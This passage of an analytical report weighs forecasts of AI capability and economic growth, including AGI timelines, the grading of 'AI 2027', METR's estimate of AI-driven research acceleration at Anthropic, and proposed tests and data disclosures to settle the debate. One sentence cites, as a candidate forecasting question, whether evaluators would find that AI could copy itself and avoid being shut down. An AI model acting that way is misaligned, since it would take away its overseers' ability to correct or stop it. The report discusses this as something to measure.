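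| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 (total growth) | AI automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | Default settings |

The two groups overlap. The economist Korinek helped write both the 2.8-point forecast and the 18% one, which differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI can do. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, wrote that he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

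The low estimates also share methods and inputs. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton used his 23% figure for profitable automation, which comes from research on computer vision. If that figure is too low for language models, several forecasts are too low for the same reason, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A survey that put the same questions to everyone found much less disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The working paper reports that the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, and that the median was the same among employees of AI companies. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium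 run and 1.7% in the long run.

The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports their growth forecast for that scenario as 3.5% by 2050. If they were certain of rapid progress, their central forecast would therefore rise by only about one percentage point, so most of their caution about growth concerns what the economy does with AI.

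A few people expect much faster growth. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who answered the institute's questions, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year. He gave a 10% chance of growth below 11%, while the economists as a group gave a 10% chance of growth above 5%.

### Dates for different milestones

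Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
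| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |

Superforecasters are people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combined with the dates they forecast, this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

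Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question on "weakly general AI" that requires a system to pass four tests, including holding a convincing text conversation and learning an old video game quickly. A harder question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. Neither requires AI to be cheap, or better than professionals in every office job.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mainly forecast when AI companies will have an automated coder. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen decades before AI meets the institute's definition of AGI.

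The group's favourite method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If present uplift were only 1.2, the same calculation would give spring 2029. A fivefold error in how much AI adds today moves the date by only a year, but changing the doubling time would matter much more.

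Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time-horizon method and the revenue method gave him almost the same date. However, he chose the inputs to all three by judgement, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a government-ordered pause would not prove them wrong.

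### Why debate has changed few minds

The Asterisk article is by a skeptic who took part in a debate on explosive growth that the magazine published in 2023. He asks why years of argument have brought the two sides no closer, and he thinks both are still using the same arguments.

His main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts from several fields concerned with threats to humanity, though Asterisk calls them AI experts. For one question, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. They had to explain their reasoning to each other, and the institute rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged them to understand that group's best arguments.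 The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, and the experts' stayed at 25%.

The tournament had 172 questions, so perhaps nobody spent enough time on this one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a longer discussion that the institute held with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the other 11, who were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

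In this second study, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4 came out, not to anything the skeptics had told them.

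The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the participants' views. The near-term economic effects of AI did not look like a strong test either.

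Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. They differed on what would follow. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

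The Asterisk article similarly argues that the evidence each side offers about growth is weak, so people reasonably stay close to the beliefs they started with. Suppose a new finding is three times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 2.5% should move to about 7%, and someone who started at 25% should move to 50%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has almost doubled. The finding would have to be 39 times as likely in the fast-growing world to bring the first person to 50%.

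Starting beliefs may be only part of the explanation. Participants in the 2023 study said one of the things most likely to change their minds was seeing their own peers change theirs. They may have trusted their peers to notice important evidence, or wanted to fit in.

Both studies also took place before AI agents could do much useful work. Results from the institute's newer panel suggest that evidence can narrow disagreements that debate did not. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months.

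### Forecasts of what AI can do

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

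Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Optimism about technology made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to people's views on long-run risks, so a good short-term record is weak evidence of who is right about 2050.

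The institute's newer panel appears to be making the same mistake. In autumn 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in 2026. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' central date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but even at the slow pace METR measured from 2019 onwards, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by August 2027.

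Some accelerationists have erred in the other direction. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered about 6% likely. With that date close, Anthropic's staff say that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. A forum post grading the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), found three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four that nobody could settle yet.

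#### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contains enough numbers for the group to check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the story took about 18 months. The scenario had OpenAI's valuation growing from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but it didn't reach $500 billion until October. Scores on SWE-bench also rose more slowly than predicted, while revenue grew slightly faster.

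By August 2026, the forecasters put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace and used 75% for their own forecasts. They had dropped some old predictions and changed how they graded others, so the new figure doesn't show that progress had caught up. The first grade would also have been 75% if they had averaged individual predictions instead of categories. The forecasters also decide which outcomes count as matches, though they do report mistakes, including their expectation that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026.

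Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario does not necessarily mean a forecast failed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, its authors thought this had been too optimistic. METR's November findings imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, the research behind the rest was about 1.9 times as fast. The prediction no longer looks far off, though the match is partly luck, since both METR's estimate of AI's share and Greenblatt's third are guesses.

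More cautious forecasters did worse here. According to the blogger Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their forecasts could still prove nearly right, because METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration near 1.3 times. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic, which could see its internal data, had estimated at least 1.5 times.

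### Forecasts of what AI does to the economy

A forecaster who is right about AI systems can still be wrong about their effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
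| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, but underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure, the top of the growth range many of them used, would have given only $19 billion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them later, so the two groups' disagreement is probably about what high scores lead to.

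The economic forecasts in *AI 2027* have had similarly mixed results. The scenario had the leading company reach a revenue run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion in October, but investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Predictions that AI would soon replace workers have often failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they still could not. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still hire radiologists. Hinton's larger mistake was about the job itself. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other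 doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

In 2025, Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The first year passed without losses on that scale, but the forecast runs until 2030. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations has fallen, though by much less than half.

Many skeptical economic forecasts cover a decade, so there has been less time to test them. But one assumption already looks too slow. Penn Wharton assumed that 40–50% of workers would use AI by the end of its first decade, and in the Real-Time Population Survey the share passed 45% less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The forecast of 0.15 percentage points of extra growth could still be right if most of those workers gain little from AI.

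### What forecasters stand to gain

May argues in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that incentives distort the arguments on both sides. The head of an AI company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. Writers and academics whose work AI threatens have a reason to accept weak arguments that AI is useless. An economist may also risk less by predicting 2.5% growth along with everyone else than by predicting 20% alone.

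These motives do not predict people's forecasts very well. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, yet he has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. Employees of AI companies, who would gain from an economic boom, gave the same median growth forecast as academic economists.

People with a stake may also know more than outsiders. Anthropic had commercial reasons to report a large speed-up, but its estimate was closer to METR's later finding than the forecasts of METR staff, who had no such incentive. Investors would have had good reason to distrust the company's figure before METR checked it, but assuming it was too high would have been a mistake.

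## Observations that would separate the two positions

We can test a forecast against later events, but not by examining the forecaster's motives. An event favours one position only to the extent that this position made it more probable than the rival position did. If both sides had given a 90% chance that AI would pass some difficult exam, a pass would not help us choose between them, however impressive it was.

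Suppose accelerationists gave an event a 60% chance and skeptics gave it 30%. If the event happens, the odds that the accelerationists are right double, because they gave it twice the chance that skeptics did. A reader who started at even odds moves to two to one, or 67%. A reader who gave the accelerationists a 10% chance of being right moves from one to nine to two to nine, or 18%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds shrink to four sevenths of what they were, because accelerationists gave that outcome a 40% chance and skeptics gave it 70%. The first reader then moves from even odds to 36%, and the second from 10% to 6%.

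Treating each side as having a single view is a simplification. Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and doubt only that the economy will keep up, so faster AI progress doesn't count against their view. A useful test has to specify whether it measures AI progress or how fast the economy absorbs AI.

### Five measures of one coding boom

By autumn 2026, at least five measures had risen quickly: scores on capability indices, the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produced, their estimates of their productivity, Anthropic's revenue, and AI spending by its heaviest business users. If each one doubled the odds, the five together would multiply them by 32. The reader who started at 10% would end at 78%.

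But a single cause could have produced all five. When AI gets much better at programming, test scores rise because many tests involve programming. Engineers also write more code and feel more productive, Claude Code sells well, and software companies spend more on AI. If accelerationists gave this coding boom a 60% chance and skeptics gave it 30%, the boom doubles the odds only once, and the doubtful reader should go no higher than 18%.

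Extra measures still help a little, because any one of them could falsely indicate a boom or miss a real one. Suppose each measure has a 90% chance of rising if there is a boom and a 20% chance if there isn't. One rising measure then multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and all five together multiply them by 2.0. Treating the five as independent would multiply the odds by almost eight. Better evidence would be a measure that a coding boom would not change by itself, such as how often AI settles insurance claims without help.

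### Tests, thresholds and dates

Three of the thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's safety policy, the bet between Moll and MacAskill, and a 2025 METR study of forecasts about effective compute (training compute combined with better algorithms). Cunningham and colleagues report that experts in that study gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. The thresholds marked "proposed" are new and do not come from either side.

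| Test | Accelerationists expect | Skeptics expect | Threshold | Readable by | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up capability growth | A lasting doubling | A brief jump or a smaller effect | Twice the earlier pace because of AI (Anthropic's policy), for 12 months (proposed) | End of 2027 | An unusually slow earlier period |
| The acceleration continues | A pace that keeps rising | A steeper line at most | Effective compute grows three times as fast (METR's 2025 study) | End of 2029 | A surge in spending on chips |
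| Compute growth slows | Better algorithms make up the loss | AI progress slows too | Capabilities index keeps its earlier pace for a year (proposed) | 2029, if compute growth slows by 2028 | Developers move chips from other uses to training |
| Broad abilities improve | Gains spread to most office work | Gains stay mostly in code and mathematics | AI completes half of a fixed set of jobs outside software (proposed) | End of 2028 | Developers train on similar jobs |
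| Revenue outside software | Rapid growth in many industries | Growth mainly in coding | $400 billion a year (proposed) | Spring 2029 | Banks and shops buy AI for their programmers |
| Work handed over entirely | A large share of working hours | A few per cent | 10% of working hours (proposed) | Early 2031 | AI does extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do |
| Productivity growth | Several years far above the past range | Growth near 2% | Average of 4% a year in 2028–2030 (proposed) | March 2031 | Recovery from a recession |
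| Explosive growth | At least one year of it | None | GDP per person rises 15% in a year by the end of 2033 (Moll and MacAskill's bet) | 2034 | Several years at 12% would not count |

A test can be much more informative if it comes out one way than the other. If we treat the experts and superforecasters in METR's study as the two sides, a threefold acceleration would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 2.5. If that didn't happen, the odds would fall by only 13%, because both groups thought it unlikely.

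#### Capability growth and compute

METR's central figures for October 2026 imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. The 12-month condition guards against mistaking a one-off jump for a lasting change. Even a lasting doubling would not show that the feedback sustains itself, so the table has a separate test for continuing acceleration.

A slowdown in compute would be especially informative because it would remove the main alternative explanation for fast progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though public data since 2024 are scarce. At 4.5 index points per doubling, 4.5-fold growth adds almost ten points a year. If compute only doubled each year, it would add 4.5 points. The index's annual gain would then shrink by about five points, roughly a third of its recent pace, unless algorithms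 improved faster.

Faster improvement in algorithms might not be enough. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A to 200 leaves capability at 10,000, because T is still 100. Doubling T as well raises it to 40,000. If capability works this way, automated researchers could keep producing better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

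The finding that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones fits this example, but developers may have found such improvements only because they were looking for them. A slowdown would give developers a reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number of chips, and we could then see whether such methods exist.

We can't choose when the slowdown comes. Local opposition could cause it: Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money could also run short if the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments. A slowdown from either cause would be a better test than one caused by investors losing faith in AI. If investors lost faith, developers would probably cut research staff as well, and progress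 would slow for two reasons at once.

#### Gains outside software

In the fast scenario Transformer describes, AI first automates AI research, then learns other kinds of work within months, mostly from artificial data, and can transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement. People who believe this should expect large gains outside coding soon after AI takes over AI research.

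To test this, researchers could collect several hundred real jobs in fields other than software, such as planning a hospital's shifts or handling a disputed insurance claim. Clients would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI system had done the work. The jobs would have to stay secret, with enough spares to replace any that leaked. Because the jobs and the judges would come from outside AI companies, the results would not depend on a developer's own benchmarks.

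Slow gains outside coding could also reflect what developers choose to work on. Noah Smith's introduction to Naam's essay reproduces a post by Tanay Jaipuria, who reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI called AI's ability to do AI research the company's top priority, above making models that sell. A company with that priority might make slow progress on insurance claims because it isn't working on them.

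The revenue threshold lies between two growth paths. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion in autumn 2026. By the end of 2028, it will reach $1.4 trillion if it triples every year, or about $590 billion if it doubles. If a third of that comes from uses outside software, those uses would account for about $470 billion on the faster path and just under $200 billion on the slower one. The one-third share is a guess because neither company publishes the split, and nobody can apply this test unless they start to.

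#### Hours and productivity

The 10% threshold for work handed over entirely to AI comes from comparing Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. AI does 2% of all work without a person in the modest scenario, 9% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. Each figure is the product of the share of work AI can affect, the share of that work done with AI, and the share of that AI work done without a person. In mid-2026, workers said that AI assisted with 6.3% of their hours, which is a different measure because people were still involved in most of that work.

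Surveys that ask workers about their own hours will miss tasks that no longer take any of their time. To count those tasks, firms would have to record which ones an AI system finished without correction and how long people used to spend on them. Firms should leave out tasks they would never have paid anyone to do.

Averaging productivity growth over three years reduces the effect of unusual years. If annual growth normally varies by about 1.2 percentage points, a three-year average varies by about 0.7. An average of 4% would be 1.9 points above the long-run rate of 2.1%, or about 2.7 times the normal variation, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. A threshold of 3% would produce a false positive by chance in about one three-year period in ten. Growth of 4% would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's forecast, but not against Moll and Imas's baseline.

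### The data that AI companies could publish

Several of these tests depend on figures that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues drew up a wish list of data they think companies could measure and share. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies; how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI models; and how much the models contribute directly, such as the share of technical advances AI produced.

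Outsiders need to know the training compute of models released since 2024 to separate algorithmic progress from the effect of more chips. Cunningham and colleagues would also like separate efficiency estimates for small and large models, which would show how much algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI models would indicate how useful it thinks AI is for research. If the company moves money towards whatever adds most, and running AI models takes 30% of the budget, it must expect 1% more AI work to add about 0.3% to its research effort. That expectation could be wrong, but the company would be spending money on it. OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in the share of research compute running its coding models. That share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would imply very different strengths of feedback.

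Data on total research spending would also help, but companies would have to adjust it for prices. If a company's spending triples while the average price of chips, salaries and other inputs falls by 20%, it is buying 3.75 times as much research.

Some items on the list require experiments. A company could randomly give some researchers a newer model than others and compare their output. It could also give teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers 20%, 20% and 80%. Two independent gains of 20% would combine to 44%, so 80% means that researchers and compute depend heavily on each other. A company that added a million AI researchers would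 then soon run short of chips. If the third answer were 44%, doubling the researchers would add 20% to progress with or without extra compute.

The list also includes records that link AI use on particular tasks to the output of the same firm or industry. These records would help with the productivity test more than another survey of whether firms use AI, but AI companies can't supply the output figures by themselves.

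#### What outside evaluators need to see

All of this would need to be checkable as well as published. Anthropic gave METR much of what an evaluator needs. According to METR's summary, which thezvi reproduces, this included sample tasks with their marking guides, the money agents spent on those tasks, records of which staff had produced which advances, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed on the subject.

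With such material, an evaluator can recalculate a growth rate instead of accepting the company's figure. The evaluator should also be able to compare reported compute with the company's bills, see every model that finished training, and choose whom to interview. Access to private evidence has already allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, included a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

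Evaluators also need the right to publish enough for others to check their reasoning, a right Anthropic did not give METR. Sam McCandlish's concern about helping other developers go faster is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but a weaker reason to withhold totals and ratios. A competitor who learns that algorithms improved fivefold in a year does not learn how, though it might decide to invest more.

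When evidence has to stay secret, a second team could examine the same documents and publish its own estimate. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised to host outside evaluators permanently, which McCandlish describes in ETV Bharat as separate from METR's study. If those evaluators can repeat METR's measurements after each new model, they will be able to tell a jump from a lasting change much sooner than a single 11-week visit would allow.

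### The order in which evidence arrives

Data from inside AI companies are available soonest. METR published its findings within weeks of the last training run it examined. Revenue figures come out a few weeks after each quarter, but a trend takes several quarters to see. Surveys of firms and workers are also frequent, but it may take years for the hours handed over to AI to become a noticeable share of all work. The productivity test takes the longest, because it needs three years of data and the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its figures.

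The earliest evidence is also the hardest for the public to check, and checking it may get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Unless researchers build harder tests before models reach the limit of the existing ones, the observation in the first row of the table could become impossible to interpret around the time it starts to matter.

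Some decisions will have to be made before the slower measures are available. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that wanted rules in place by then would have to write them in 2027, with perhaps one more year of research and revenue data. The productivity figures for 2028–2030 would arrive three years after OpenAI's target date, and a government that waited for them would in effect be acting as if the skeptics were right.

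Acting early on the evidence that arrives quickly is also risky, because data on AI research are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or banks will change. This risk matters less for rules about AI development, which depend mostly on the pace of research, than for decisions about pensions, taxes or retraining, which depend on how AI affects jobs. Governments can adjust many of these economic policies as evidence on employment and productivity comes in.

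### Results that both sides can explain

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, 21.7% of American firms had reported using AI in the Census Bureau's July survey, and productivity had grown by 2.1% in a year. A skeptic can say that this is how diffusion works, with the economy taking decades to follow the technology. An accelerationist can say that the economic effects are coming, or that AI is not yet good enough but soon will be. If skeptics had given modest adoption alongside rapid capability gains an 80% chance and accelerationists had given it 70%, seeing it would lower the odds that accelerationists are right by only an eighth.

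Steady AI progress is also consistent with both positions. A skeptic can take a straight line on the capabilities index as a sign that AI adds little to research, while an accelerationist can use Naam's point that developers may need better AI just to maintain their pace to argue that AI already adds a lot. To separate the two readings, both sides would have to say how fast they think progress would have been without AI.

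Each side can make its position easier to test by setting limits in advance. Accelerationists should state the longest delay they would accept between a capability and its economic effect. Amodei has come close by allowing at most five years between the arrival of a "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue. But we can't measure that delay until he also says how we would know that the "country of geniuses" had arrived.

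Skeptics should name an early result that would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would fail if someone deployed strong AGI within a decade, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. They could instead say how they would respond if AI completed half of the jobs outside software by the end of 2028. Skeptics who rely on slow diffusion could also commit to giving up the comparison with electricity if firms handed over a specified number of working hours to AI by 2030.

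Both sides should attach probabilities to these results, name the data source, and agree on what would cancel the test. A government-ordered pause, for instance, would prevent an acceleration without showing that one was impossible.

Before the next assessment, the two sides should also agree on how to analyze the data, such as which models to include, when the comparison period starts and which index to use. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If people can choose a method after seeing the scores, a skeptic can pick 1.1 and an accelerationist 2.9.
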